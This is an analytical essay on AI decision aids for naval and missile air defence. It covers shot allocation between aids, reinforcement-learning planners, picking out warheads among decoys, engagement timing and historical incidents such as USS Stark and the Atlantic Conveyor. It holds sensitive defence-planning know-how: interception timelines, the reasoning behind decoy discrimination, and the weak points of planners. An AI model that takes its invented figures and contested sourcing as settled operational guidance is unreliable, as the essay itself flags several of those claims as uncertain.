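Even within one raid, an aid can go wrong by optimising each round separately. Chen and colleagues proved that, for two threats, the later the deadline, the more the best first round concentrates on the threat that is harder to destroy. This holds whether the goal is to clear the raid by the deadline or to avoid wasted shots. An aid that considered only the current round would tend to assign shots to the easier threat, where they are more likely to succeed.

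One way to account for later attacks is to predict the consequences of each option. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020) studied an aid that would develop several options and predict their consequences. The paper left the simulation of multiple engagements to future work, but the conflict between defending against this raid and defending against the next arises in those engagements.

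### Two aids at one airfield

Two aids with different objectives can also produce conflicting plans. In an area-defence scenario described by Cruz and colleagues, US forces are defending a forward base and its airfield. Patriot missiles protect the airfield, and the longer-range THAAD system covers the base and a nearby city. A Marine Corps radar monitors the airspace, and fighters patrol it. A strategic aid recommends stopping the enemy bombers, but the local aid targets their cruise missiles.

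The bombers have launched the cruise missiles from far away. The local sensors do not detect them, but early-warning radars elsewhere in the region do, and the strategic aid passes this information and its own recommendation to the aid at the base. There is no procedure for resolving the disagreement between the two aids, and the attack on the airfield succeeds.

The study divides the causes of its two hazards between the two levels of command.

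| Hazard | Failures at the strategic level | Failures at the local level |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody engages the threat | The aid cannot process a disagreement; it updates its recommendation too late | Mistrust of the strategic aid; no procedure for disagreement; the local response is not reported upwards |
| The defenders engage the threat but do not neutralise it | The aid recommends an ineffective assignment of forces | Commanders choose ineffective forces |

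The study attributes the conflict to "bias" and compares the two levels to decision trees, a type of learned model. A training method that finds a small tree fitting its data will not consider a larger one, and a local aid may similarly settle on an answer that fits its own small area. The comparison is loose, and the conflict can arise without bias.

Suppose the fighters can either stop the cruise missiles, which prevents 20 units of damage today, or destroy the bombers, which prevents 30 units over the following week. If the local aid's objective covers only today's attack, it scores stopping the missiles at 20 and destroying the bombers at 0. If the strategic aid's objective covers the whole week, it scores them at 20 and 30. Both calculations are correct, and more training data would not make the aids rank the options the same way.

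The problem is worse if the local decision isn't reported, because the strategic aid may still list the fighters as assigned to the bombers when they have gone after the missiles. Commanders who rely on that list have no reason to send anything else, so the bombers escape even though nobody decided to let them go.

Cruz and colleagues recommend programming each aid to combine information from all the others, work out which threat is most critical and deal with that one first. They also recommend that the armed services agree on the requirements and test whether their aids are compatible. Sharing information would fix the out-of-date list, but it would not settle which threat is most critical, because that depends on whose losses count and over what period. Commanders would have to decide both beforehand and write them into the concept of operations.

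### From an airfield to a group of ships

*Selection and distribution of weapon systems for early stage ship design* (Van der Woerd, 2025) describes a similar division of responsibility in a naval task force, where a force commander is responsible for the whole group and a commanding officer for each ship. The most valuable ships usually carry only short-range defences and depend on air-defence frigates, whose weapons have the range to protect other ships.

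In the earlier frigate example, an aid that plans for the whole group would recommend two interceptors for the missile heading for the carrier and one for the missile heading for the frigate. An aid that protects only the frigate would give the missile heading for the carrier a value of zero and recommend using all three interceptors to defend the frigate. The frigate would then be almost certain to survive, but the expected loss to the group would be 10.11 instead of 2.1.

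Ships can also coordinate their fire poorly when their aids use the same objective. Suppose two frigates have one interceptor each and face the same two missiles. If each aid plans as though its ship were alone, both will recommend firing at the carrier missile, and the expected loss is 4.9, compared with 4.2 for one shot at each missile. If each aid assumes that the other frigate will fire at the carrier missile, neither ship does, and the expected loss rises to 10.36.

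Both mistakes come from a lack of coordination. *Weapon-Target Assignment for Air Defense of Naval Forces* (Arslan, 2024) treats coordination and automation between sensors and weapons as a requirement for both single ships and groups of ships. In van der Woerd's simulated test cases, cooperation between the ships made the task force more effective and reduced its costs.

A carrier group has one advantage over the airfield, because it normally puts one ship in charge of coordinating its air defence, so somebody has the authority to settle a disagreement between aids. USS Gettysburg had this role in the Harry S. Truman group. But a sea-skimming missile may arrive before that person can settle the disagreement. A rule written in advance could cover most cases. For example, it might give the group's plan priority unless a missile is about to hit the ship and no other ship has engaged that missile.

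The airfield scenario, with its fixed base, also leaves out the difficulty that ships constantly move. A frigate that could protect the carrier ten minutes ago may now be too far away. An aid that plans for the group therefore needs every ship's current position and remaining weapons. If a data link fails, the aid's plan may depend on interceptors that another ship has already fired.

### Planners that learn from simulated raids

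Researchers increasingly use reinforcement learning to build planners for problems like these. The program, called an agent, chooses actions in a simulated attack and receives a numerical reward for the result. Training adjusts the agent's weights so that actions that earned high rewards become more likely. After enough simulated attacks, the agent can produce a plan almost immediately, because the slow computation happened during training.

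*Artificial Intelligence in Combat Decision-making* argues for learned planners on the grounds that earlier methods oversimplified the problem, needed heavy computing, adapted poorly to disruptive events and had to recalculate when the number of weapons or threats changed. Speed is probably the strongest of these arguments. *A transformer-based reinforcement learning approach for scalable weapon target assignment* (2025) reports that its learned model outperformed selected exact and heuristic algorithms. An exact algorithm finds the best plan if it has time to finish, so a learned planner can beat it only by being faster or when both face a time limit, as they would on a ship under attack.

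Naval research has directly addressed how to save interceptors. In *Constrained deep reinforcement learning for maritime platform defense*, Markowitz (2024) trained an agent to schedule a simulated fleet's countermeasures against repeated raids. The agent first learned to defend the fleet reliably. Training then also rewarded it for using fewer interceptors, subject to a minimum standard of defence. Markowitz could tune the agent to save a significant number of interceptors with very little loss of reliability, or to save more while staying close to a chosen standard.

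That standard was the average time before a threat hit the fleet, and an average can hide occasional early hits. A fleet that goes 60 minutes without a hit in each of 100 simulations has the same average as one that goes 65 minutes in 90 of them and 15 minutes in the other ten. A navy would probably want a separate limit on the share of simulations with early hits.

*Air-Sea Cooperative Missile Interception Task Allocation via Heterogeneous-Agent PPO* (2026) treats ships and aircraft as separate agents with different abilities that defend together, in a simulation that models radar, missile flight and damage. Certain events during the engagement trigger a new allocation of tasks. If a misfire were one of those events, the reallocation would supply part of the plan that Cruz and colleagues found missing. The paper reports a significantly higher interception rate against anti-ship missiles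 and presents the method as a remedy for the slow response of traditional allocation.

Its training method may also have a weakness. Successful interceptions are rare early in training, so the agents get little reward to learn from. The developers added a second network that predicts the chance of a hit, and the agents earn extra reward when the prediction is high. If the predictions were too optimistic about one type of missile, the agents could learn to send too few interceptors against it. This would have the same effect as the 0.95 error, but nobody could find it by checking a single number in the planner.

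*Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cooperative Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment in a Multiagent Engagement* (Merkulov, Iceland and colleagues, 2025) addresses misses with two waves of interceptors. The first wave attacks targets chosen in advance, and the second follows and helps pursue any that survive. This saves the time a ship would need to check the result and launch again, but it puts interceptors in the air before anybody knows whether they are needed. The simulated targets follow predefined paths, and a real missile might turn in a way that leaves the second wave badly placed.

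Learned planners can also manage soft kill. In *Decision-Making for Ship Formation Centroid Jamming Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Yi and colleagues (2025) noted that few models cover groups of ships using centroid jamming, and built a two-dimensional one. In centroid jamming, a ship releases a cloud of reflectors nearby so that the missile steers for the middle of the combined radar echo and misses.

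Some of the clearest comparisons come from outside naval defence. In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025), a learned agent defending ground zones from drones consistently allowed less damage on average than handwritten rules over hundreds of simulated attacks. *Reinforcement Learning-based Threat Assessment* (2025) tested learned threat ranking in a tower-defence game and found that it let fewer attackers through and used less ammunition. Handwritten rules are a fairly easy baseline to beat. A more useful test for a navy would compare the agent with a conventional optimiser given the same data and the same few seconds to plan.

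All of these planners learned from simulations, so the main uncertainty is how they would perform in a raid that their developers did not simulate. Developers can vary the number of ships, their positions, their stocks of weapons and the mix of threats during training, and agents trained this way have coped well with such changes in further simulations. It is less clear what they would do against a new tactic. For example, if every threat in training was worth shooting at, an agent may use up its interceptors on cheap drones sent ahead to draw fire.

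There is also little experience of using such agents as advisers. Schadd, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, write that most defence research on reinforcement learning has aimed at agents that act by themselves. Their review for a NATO research group of eight nations covers 20 applications that support a human decision, from long-term defence planning to the use of forces in combat.

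A learned planner is also harder to correct during a war. If intelligence officers find that a missile is harder to hit than they thought, an engineer can lower the kill probability in a conventional optimiser from 0.95 to 0.7 and get a new plan straight away. In a learned planner, the old figure may have shaped thousands of weights through the simulator, so correcting it requires retraining. Developers can avoid this by making the kill probability an input to the planner and varying it during training. Ordinary software can also use the latest figures to calculate the expected loss of both the planner's recommendation and a simple alternative, such as an even spread of shots. If the simple plan has the lower expected loss, the software can show the crew both.

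## How can the wrong object be chosen as the lethal one?

In the raids described so far, each incoming missile was a single object. But a ballistic missile can also arrive as a group of objects, and usually only the warhead is lethal. An aid could detect such an attack in time, rank it correctly, recommend the right type of interceptor and still send the interceptor at an empty rocket stage.

### Why one missile becomes many objects

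A ballistic missile's engines burn only at the start of its flight. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts this phase at three to five minutes for an intercontinental missile. After the last stage burns out, the warhead separates from it, and both coast through space with whatever else has come off the missile, such as insulation, broken parts and perhaps decoys. There is almost no air to slow them, so a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path. For a missile fired from North Korea at the continental United States, this coasting phase, called midcourse, lasts about 20 to 30 minutes.

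Air drag begins to separate lighter objects from the warhead at an altitude of about 100 kilometres. An object with the same size and shape as the warhead but a hundredth of its mass slows a hundred times as quickly. But by then, an intercontinental warhead is less than a minute from its target. Many short-range ballistic missiles don't present this problem because their warheads stay attached to the missile body.

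US ships fire the SM-3 interceptor at ballistic missiles in space. It releases a small kill vehicle, which has no explosive charge and destroys its target by steering into it. A warhead is about a metre long, so a kill vehicle that passes ten metres away does no damage. A person or a machine therefore has to pick one object for each kill vehicle.

### What the sensors measure

Radar measures each object's position, speed and echo strength. An echo that rises and falls regularly suggests an object that is spinning or tumbling. A radar with fine enough resolution can also estimate an object's length along the line of sight. Infrared sensors measure brightness, which depends on an object's temperature, size and surface. The combat system compares these measurements with those expected from a warhead. An enemy can interfere with the comparison by making decoys that resemble the warhead or by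 disguising the warhead.

The ship's radar tracks the group of objects and guides the SM-3 towards it, then the kill vehicle uses its own infrared seeker to home in on the target. GAO's *Missile Defense*, a 2018 report by the US Congress's audit agency, lists a seeker that is better at telling objects apart among the improvements in the Block IB version of the SM-3. The later Block IIA has a more sensitive seeker.

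A kill vehicle gets its best view very late. For the land-based interceptors that protect the United States, the American Physical Society estimates that the objects appear as points of light about a minute before impact. The kill vehicle cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds. If it is heading for the spent stage and the warhead is three kilometres to one side, changing target with 60 seconds left requires a sideways speed of about 50 metres per second. With ten seconds left, it requires 300 metres per second, which may take more fuel than the kill vehicle has.

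### From a homeland scenario to a ship

Cruz and colleagues place this hazard only in the homeland-defence scenario. In that scenario, national commanders choose the response, and the aid uses data from satellites, a floating radar and a transportable radar.

A ship that tries to hit a separated warhead in space faces the same basic problem. A 2012 National Academies study for Congress, quoted by the American Physical Society, concluded that "no practical missile defense system can avoid the need for midcourse discrimination". Engineers use "discrimination" to mean picking out the warhead.

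Aegis ships first received ballistic missile defences to protect carrier groups against short- to intermediate-range missiles, which give a crew less time than an intercontinental missile does. The existing Aegis radars work at a longer wavelength than the Army's THAAD radar and are worse at separating objects by distance. However, a ship that is itself the target can wait until air resistance has exposed the lightest decoys and then fire an SM-6, which intercepts inside the atmosphere, an option that a crew using the SM-3 to protect a distant port does not have.

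### How each failure could lead to the wrong choice

The study lists four failure modes for this hazard but does not explain how any of them would lead to the wrong object being chosen. The list does not include a classifier mistaking a decoy for the warhead. The examples below are invented.

**A wrong impact calculation.** An aid might rank the objects by where they will land. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed *v* has a range of

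*R* = *v*² / *g*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A range of 1,000 kilometres requires about 3.1 kilometres per second, and an error of only 10 metres per second moves the predicted landing point by 6.4 kilometres. Suppose the warhead is heading for a port and the spent stage for empty hills behind it. If the aid underestimates the warhead's speed by that much, it predicts a splash in the sea. A rule that ignores objects falling in the sea would then remove the warhead from the list and leave the stage on it.

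**An undetected error in a subsystem** can make the aid choose the wrong object. Suppose the aid expects the warhead to have an infrared brightness of 100, and the spent stage has a brightness of 130. A faulty sensor reads everything 25 per cent too low, so the warhead appears as 75 and the stage as 97.5. The aid picks the stage because its reading is closer to 100. A classifier trained only on data from working sensors could make this mistake with high confidence. Cruz and colleagues repeat their remedy for calculation errors but add that error detection must be switched on. Only this addition deals with the fault directly. Ordinary software could detect the error by checking the sensor against a star of known brightness.

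**An outdated concept of operations** might require the crew to engage the object with the largest radar echo, because that was the warhead on an older missile. On a newer missile, the largest echo could come from the stage. The study recommends updating the concept of operations at least once a year and the ship's data on enemy forces at least once a month. Updating both at least monthly makes more sense, since a plan written around one missile becomes outdated when the information about that missile does.

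**Limited training** matters because operators will rarely, if ever, have seen a real group of objects. The study proposes training for newcomers and annual refreshers, which would help operators recognise an uncertain choice and know what to do about it, but would not show them which object is the warhead. If the training simulator uses the same file of warhead characteristics as the aid, the crew will also learn to expect any errors in that file.

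### Why a second interceptor may not help

If the aid has an 80 per cent chance of choosing the warhead, and an interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of hitting whichever object it is aimed at, one shot has a 72 per cent chance of success. The benefit of a second shot depends on how the defenders choose its target.

| Interceptors fired | Calculation | Chance of destroying the warhead |
|---|---|---|
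| One | 0.8 × 0.9 | 72% |
| Two, with independent choices | 1 − (1 − 0.72)² | 92% |
| Two at the same chosen object | 0.8 × (1 − 0.1²) | 79% |

If both interceptors go to the same object, the second protects only against a miss. Even ten interceptors could not raise the chance of success above 80 per cent, because they would all fail if the choice was wrong. The American Physical Society likewise says of the land-based system that extra interceptors do not help if the defence cannot tell the warhead from the other objects.

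The 92 per cent would be hard to achieve in practice. Two kill vehicles observe the group separately with their own seekers, but if they compare it with the same stored description of a warhead, a mistake in that description affects both choices.

Firing at two different objects can be better than firing twice at the one most likely to be the warhead. If each shot has a 0.9 chance of destroying its target, and the group has only two plausible objects, with chances of 0.8 and 0.2 of being the warhead, one shot at each succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Two shots at the more likely object succeed about 79 per cent of the time. If the group has more than two plausible objects and the most likely one still has a 0.8 chance, a second shot at it adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.072, to the chance of success. A shot at the second most likely object adds 0.9*q*, where *q* is the chance that this object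 is the warhead, so it is the better target for the second shot whenever *q* is above 0.08.

An aid can apply this rule only if it gives the crew a calibrated score for every object. If it displays only the highest-scoring object, the crew can't tell whether another scored nearly as high.

Spreading shots also uses up interceptors quickly. The American Physical Society expects the land-based system to fire four or five at each object that might be the warhead. At four each, its 44 interceptors would cover 11 objects. An SM-3 Block IIA cost about $39 million in fiscal year 2017, according to GAO, so a ship that fired one at each of ten objects would spend roughly $390 million against a single incoming missile. The supply of interceptors on board would probably be a tighter limit than money. If there is time, checking the result of each shot before firing again uses fewer interceptors.

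### Machine learning and the shortage of flights

Little is public about using machine learning to pick out the warhead, though the US Missile Defense Agency has at least been building the means to try it. *Advanced Concepts and Performance Assessment* (2019), an agency budget document, records an extra $2.6 million in fiscal year 2018 for computing infrastructure to develop and test machine-learning solutions, which may not be all the agency spent on AI. Helfrich (2021), in *DoD officials cite AI as a potential tool to bolster missile defense*, reported that the agency's director, Vice Admiral Jon Hill, described using machine learning to find "interesting attributes" in the vast data from missile tests. Studying old test data ashore is very different from choosing a target during an attack, and there is no public evidence that any ship uses a learned classifier to select the warhead. The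 learned weights in Aegis radars have a different task, separating threats such as drones from other tracks.

The academic paper *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase* (2022) proposes choosing the lethal object by combining the decisions of several sensors, with more weight on some than on others. This is promising because radar and infrared sensors measure different properties, so a decoy that passes for a warhead on one may not do so on the other. It is also a practical way to get closer to the independent choices in the table. The open research on radar recognition from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns vehicles, drones and ships.

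A classifier for warheads needs labelled examples, but few test flights are available to provide them. The United States tested its land-based interceptors against targets only 20 times in 25 years. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a classifier picks the wrong object less than 5 per cent of the time, testers would need 59 flights without a mistake (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). At the land-based system's pace, that would take about 74 years. The Navy tests more often, with two SM-3 Block IIA intercept attempts in fiscal year 2017, but at that rate it would still need decades.

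A classifier could also learn the wrong cues from the existing flight tests. When tests of the land-based system included decoys, the designers made them much brighter or much dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. In every successful test, the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. A classifier trained on those flights could learn to identify the warhead as the sunlit object of medium brightness. It would then do well in similar tests but might fail against an attack at night.

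Developers have to rely on simulation, which *CNN-Based Target Recognition and Identification for Infrared Imaging in Defense Systems* (2019) describes as the usual solution for military images. Camus and colleagues point out that even a faithful simulator does not cover the full range of real measurements, and the output of a fast, oversimplified one may not overlap with them at all.

Researchers can test a vehicle classifier on public radar images of real vehicles, but an enemy's warheads and decoys are secret. The American Physical Society reports that the Missile Defense Agency wrote its own models of enemy missiles, and that in 2018 the Defense Intelligence Agency had not validated them and the Pentagon's testing authority had not accredited them. In 2021 that authority still judged that the simulations' treatment of decoys and debris lagged behind realistic threats. A classifier trained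 on such simulations would learn the agency's assumptions about decoys, which may not match the enemy's actual decoys.

### Do the tests show that interceptors can handle decoys?

Official and independent assessments of the land-based system seem to contradict each other. A 2024 report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, concluded that the system had demonstrated it could defend the United States against a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures" (simple decoys and similar aids). The American Physical Society, which quotes that finding, concluded that the system could not be expected to work reliably against more than the simplest attacks. It counted 11 successful intercepts in the 20 tests and noted that no test up to 2021 had included complex countermeasures.

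The two sides disagree less than it seems, because both accept that the defence has some ability against a few simple missiles. They differ mainly over how useful that ability is, which depends on what an enemy would send. The physicists cite a 1999 US intelligence assessment that countries with new long-range missiles would probably develop their own countermeasures. That is reasonable, but what North Korea has built is not public, and a decoy with a convincing design can fail to deploy properly.

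The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, an assessment of the planned US national missile shield, repeats the physicists' conclusion. This adds little independent support, because Laura Grego, who co-chaired the physicists' study, is also affiliated with the Union of Concerned Scientists. *Golden Dome* also says that recent Israeli and American successes against Iranian ballistic missiles do not show that the shield would work. That point is useful, since those missiles were not intercontinental.

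There is less evidence from ships. In November 2015 the Missile Defense Agency planned for an Aegis ship to engage a ballistic missile amid the debris of another intercept, while also defending itself against a cruise missile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD) Program* (2018), the ship hit the cruise missile, but its SM-3 failed in flight, and a THAAD interceptor destroyed the ballistic missile. The test produced useful data on tracking, but it couldn't show whether the SM-3 would have picked the right object out of the debris.

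Five years later, a ship near Hawaii used an SM-3 Block IIA to destroy the warhead of an intercontinental-range target, a real achievement for an interceptor designed for shorter-range missiles. But GAO described the conditions as highly favourable, and Hill said that the ship had to move to a better position and the interceptor had to steer harder than in any earlier test. A 2017 House bill had called for a test against a "simple" intercontinental threat but only a plan for a "complex" one. The physicists consider Aegis vulnerable to the same countermeasures as the land-based system. Their study did not examine shorter-range missiles, however, so it does not establish how well a ship would do against those.

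Outsiders cannot resolve the dispute because the most relevant data are secret. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, studied the land-based system and another that also destroys warheads by collision in *MDA Discrimination*. The group recommended giving outside laboratories and academics full inside knowledge of the relevant programmes so that they could devise countermeasures to challenge the defence. A machine-learning aid would need the same kind of testing, by a team free to design decoys that the aid's developers have never seen.

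### The target marked as friendly

In June 2017 the destroyer USS John Paul Jones fired an SM-3 Block IIA at a medium-range ballistic missile target off Hawaii and missed. The Missile Defense Agency announced the failure without giving a cause. A month later, the Defense News article *Sailor error led to failed US Navy ballistic missile intercept test* reported that a sailor in charge of the ship's data links had accidentally marked the target as friendly, which made the interceptor destroy itself in flight.

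That account rests on one anonymous source. Lieutenant General Sam Greaves, who then led the agency, said investigators had ruled out the interceptor and the Aegis system as the root cause, but he did not comment on the sailor. CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* attributes the explanation to the agency, which goes further than the news report it cites. Military Times' *Sailor error led to failed US Navy ballistic missile intercept test* (2017) is the same story, so it is not a second source.

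The official record is consistent with the story but does not confirm it. GAO reported in 2018 that a review board had found no fault in the interceptor's design or performance, and that the Navy was considering changes to its tactics and procedures. One would expect such changes after a crew mistake, but GAO did not mention a friendly label. The next Block IIA failure, in January 2018, had a different cause. DOT&E reported that a rocket motor had not ignited.

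If the story is true, the ship had found the right object and a single wrong entry cancelled the shot, so nobody chose the wrong object from a group. A learned aid that could change track identities in the combat system could cancel a shot in the same way, and might do so for several tracks at once.

Removing the self-destruct function would be a poor remedy because the function exists to protect friendly forces. The crews of the two Super Hornets needed a quick abort from USS Gettysburg. Instead, the software should stop an engagement immediately when someone marks a low-flying aircraft as friendly, but could require confirmation first when the object is coasting through space on a path towards a defended port. The only friendly object likely to be there is another ship's interceptor.

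## How can a countermeasure be used at the wrong place or time?

A crew can pick the right target and a suitable weapon and still fire too late, or fire where the result harms another ship. Cruz and colleagues treat both problems as one hazard, the wrong place or time of a countermeasure's impact, and analyse it only for an intercontinental missile aimed at the United States. A ship facing a sea-skimming missile has much less time than the defenders in that scenario, mainly because the curve of the earth hides the missile until it is close.

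### How many seconds does a ship have?

A ship's radar cannot detect a low missile until the missile comes over the horizon. If the radar is *h*₁ metres above the water and the missile *h*₂ metres, that happens at a distance in kilometres of about

*d* = 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

The factor of 4.12 allows for air normally bending radar waves slightly downwards. With a radar at 16 metres and a missile at 5 metres, *d* is 4.12 × (4 + 2.24), or about 26 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 86 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres per second covers it in 29 seconds.

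The crew cannot use all of this time. Suppose it needs 15 seconds from first detection to launch, and the interceptor averages 900 metres per second. After the interceptor reaches the missile, the crew needs another 10 seconds to judge the result and launch again. Suppose also that an interception within 1.5 kilometres of the ship is too close to be safe. If the missile flies at speed *v* and the crew launches after *t* seconds, the two meet at a distance from the ship of

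*R* = (*d* − *vt*) × 900 / (900 + *v*)

| | 300 m/s | 600 m/s | 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile hits the ship if nothing stops it | 86 s | 43 s | 29 s |
| First interception | 33 s, 15.9 km away | 26 s, 10 km away | 22 s, 6.1 km away |
| Second launch | 43 s | 36 s | Too late |
| Second interception | 53 s, 9.7 km away | 39 s, 2.4 km away | None |
| Latest first launch that leaves time for a second shot | 63 s | 19 s | 2 s |
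| Latest launch for a single interception | 79 s | 39 s | 25 s |

A crew facing the slowest missile can wait a minute after detecting it before launching an interceptor, and still have time to fire a second if the first misses. To get that second chance against the fastest missile, the crew would have to launch within two seconds of detection, so the practical choice is to fire two interceptors at once. If each interceptor has an independent 70 per cent chance of destroying the missile, both methods succeed 91 per cent of the time. Firing together always uses two interceptors, while waiting for the first result uses 1.3 on average.

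A faster aid gives the crew a second shot only if it brings the reaction time under one of these limits. Cutting that time from 22 seconds to 17 is enough against the 600-metre-per-second missile. Against the fastest missile, cutting it from 15 seconds to 5 does not allow a second shot, but it moves the first interception 4.5 kilometres farther from the ship. Earlier detection can help far more. By the same formula, an aircraft at 6,400 metres has a line of sight to the missile from about 340 kilometres away, though its radar may not be able to distinguish such a small object from the waves at that distance.

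Ballistic missiles fly high, so the horizon matters less, but they are faster. In a CBS interview about the Houthi attacks in the Red Sea, US Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said they travel at about 3,000 miles an hour, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*. The Palestine Chronicle quotes him as adding that a missile arrives about 75 seconds after launch, and that a destroyer's captain has 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot. At that speed a missile travels about 60 miles in 75 seconds, so his figures fit a fairly close launch. Some of these missiles can reach targets 300 miles away, which would take about six minutes.

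### Advice that comes late or stays too long

In 1987 the frigate USS Stark responded too late to an attack in the Persian Gulf. An Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocets, which are sea-skimming anti-ship missiles, at the ship. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *stark report*, the crew received permission to arm the launchers for chaff (clouds of metallic strips that return a radar echo) at about the time the pilot was firing the second missile. The Phalanx gun was only on standby. A lookout reported an incoming missile, but nobody passed the report to the officer who needed it. Both missiles hit, and 37 sailors died. Schulte (1994), in *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles*, attributes the failure to respond to inattentiveness and complacency. A decision aid might have helped, because a technician had heard the aircraft's radar lock on to the ship, and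 software could have turned that signal into an alarm.

Advice that arrives promptly can also go out of date before the crew acts on it. Suppose an aid detects the 600-metre-per-second missile and recommends firing one interceptor now and another if the first misses. The crew spends 25 seconds checking. If it then follows the recommendation, the first interception takes place 6.4 kilometres away, and by the time the crew can launch again the missile is 400 metres from the ship. The plan now provides only one shot, with a 70 per cent chance of success, whereas two interceptors fired together would have had a 91 per cent chance. An aid that recalculates only when the track changes would leave the old plan on the screen, because the missile's identity, course and speed have stayed the same.

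Cruz and colleagues list the failure to update time-sensitive advice under two headings, with a different remedy under each. Under slow response, they recommend a time limit for the crew's reply, followed by a new recommendation and an alert. Under the wrong place or time of impact, they only repeat their remedy for calculation errors, which would not make the aid update its advice.

The first remedy suits both cases, but a fixed limit is crude because missiles travel at different speeds. During a 20-second wait, a missile at 300 metres per second travels 6 kilometres, while one at 900 metres per second travels 18 kilometres, most of the distance from the horizon to the ship. An aid could instead calculate the last useful launch time for each track, as in the bottom rows of the table, and show the crew how many seconds remain.

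A crew also loses those seconds when it delays to compare its own plan with conflicting advice from the aid. Cruz and colleagues again suggest that the aid recalculate when the time limit passes, but that could give the crew a third plan to consider. A rule about which plan takes priority when time runs out would be more useful.

People ashore can correct some outdated information before an attack. Defense One (2025) reported that the crew of the destroyer USS Stockdale used analysis from headquarters at least three times to adjust the ship's radar and tactics in the six to nine hours before a Houthi attack. Such analysis can improve the data a decision aid starts with. Once a missile has come over the horizon, only the ship's own software is quick enough to replace a recommendation.

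An order to abort a shot also has a deadline. In the first column of the table, it must reach the interceptor within about 18 seconds of launch. In the Gettysburg case, the officer in charge of the group's command watch had still not ordered a stop after four minutes.

### When the ship gets the result wrong

If the first interception fails, the crew has 12.5 seconds to make its last useful launch against the 600-metre-per-second missile. The table assumes that judging the result and launching again takes 10 seconds, so a miss report that arrives three seconds late would leave too little time for a second shot. Cruz and colleagues list such a delay as a safety concern, along with a kill assessment that takes too long for the crew to fire again. Their model has this weakness, because after a miss the crew must repeat the whole engagement. If that took 15 seconds again, the missile would hit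 first. The aid should keep its existing identification of the missile and go straight to the next weapon.

The study also lists a miss that the system records as a kill. How often a kill message is false depends on the interceptor as well as on the assessment. Suppose an interceptor destroys 70 per cent of missiles, and the assessment is wrong a tenth of the time in both directions:

| In 1,000 shots | Interceptor destroys 70% | Interceptor destroys 20% |
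|---|---|---|
| Kills recorded as kills | 630 | 180 |
| Misses recorded as kills | 30 | 80 |
| Kill messages that are false | 30 of 660 (4.5%) | 80 of 260 (31%) |

The second column could describe a new missile that the interceptor's designers did not foresee. The assessment is as accurate as before, but nearly a third of its kill messages are false, and a crew facing the missile for the first time cannot know this.

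Even in the first column, a crew may be right to fire again after a kill message. Another interceptor has a 0.045 × 0.7 chance, or about 3.2 per cent, of destroying a missile that is still coming. Firing it is worthwhile if a hit on the ship would be more than about 31 times as bad as having one fewer interceptor on board. To judge this, the crew needs to see a probability on the screen instead of the word "kill".

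Missiles that arrive together are harder to assess. In an account on the website Think Defence, a sailor aboard the frigate HMS Brilliant during an attack in 1982 recalled two Exocets flying so close together that both appeared on one television monitor. If an interceptor destroyed one of such a pair, the radar might merge the wreckage with the surviving missile, and an aid could then close both tracks.

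A learned planner could learn to rely too heavily on kill messages during training. In Cruz and colleagues' simulation, the kill or miss message always matches the true result of the shot. An agent trained there would never encounter a false kill message, so training would give it no reason to keep a gun ready after a kill message. Developers can add late and false messages to the simulation, but they need a realistic estimate of how common these are.

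### Where the interception happens

Delay also changes where an interception happens. Against the 300-metre-per-second missile, each second of delay brings the interception 225 metres closer to the ship. If a crew plans to intercept at 15.9 kilometres but launches ten seconds late, the interception will happen at about 13.6 kilometres, perhaps beside a tanker that the original plan had avoided.

A missile's wreckage keeps moving after the missile is hit. An object 5 metres above the water takes about one second to fall, so, ignoring air resistance, pieces of a missile flying at 900 metres per second at that height can travel another 900 metres. A gun that destroys the missile 500 metres away may not save the ship from its fragments. Debris from a height of 10 kilometres takes about 45 seconds to fall and, if it is moving sideways at 300 metres per second, could land more than 13 kilometres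 away. Air resistance shortens these distances by different amounts for different pieces.

Cruz and colleagues mention collateral damage from countermeasures as a possible effect in the ballistic missile scenario. The only cause they come close to naming is a wrong "impact calculation", and they do not explain whether this means the impact of the threat or of the interceptor. An analyst adapting their tree for a ship should separate the predictions of where the missile is heading, where the interceptor will meet it and where the debris will fall. If the first is wrong, the crew may defend the wrong ship. If the second is wrong, the interceptor may miss unless its seeker can correct for the difference. If the third is wrong, debris from a successful interception may injure people below.

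### The loss of the Atlantic Conveyor

A missile keeps flying after a decoy diverts it, so the decoy's effect depends on what else is nearby. On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at a British carrier group. The Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship the navy had taken over to carry helicopters and stores, was with the group. The official despatch in The London Gazette (1982) records that the ships had a brief warning and used countermeasures, and that a hit set the Atlantic Conveyor on fire. The attack killed twelve men.

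Accounts disagree about the target. A report sent from the carrier HMS Hermes that evening said the missiles were fired at Hermes, according to the catalogue entry in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands* archive. Schulte names the frigate HMS Ambuscade, and a sailor from another frigate, HMS Alacrity, remembered them coming for his own ship and the carriers. The number of hits is less doubtful. The official Board of Inquiry, which Think Defence quotes, recorded two, although *F47 HMS Coventry MV Atlantic Conveyor sunk* counts one and says little is known of the second missile.

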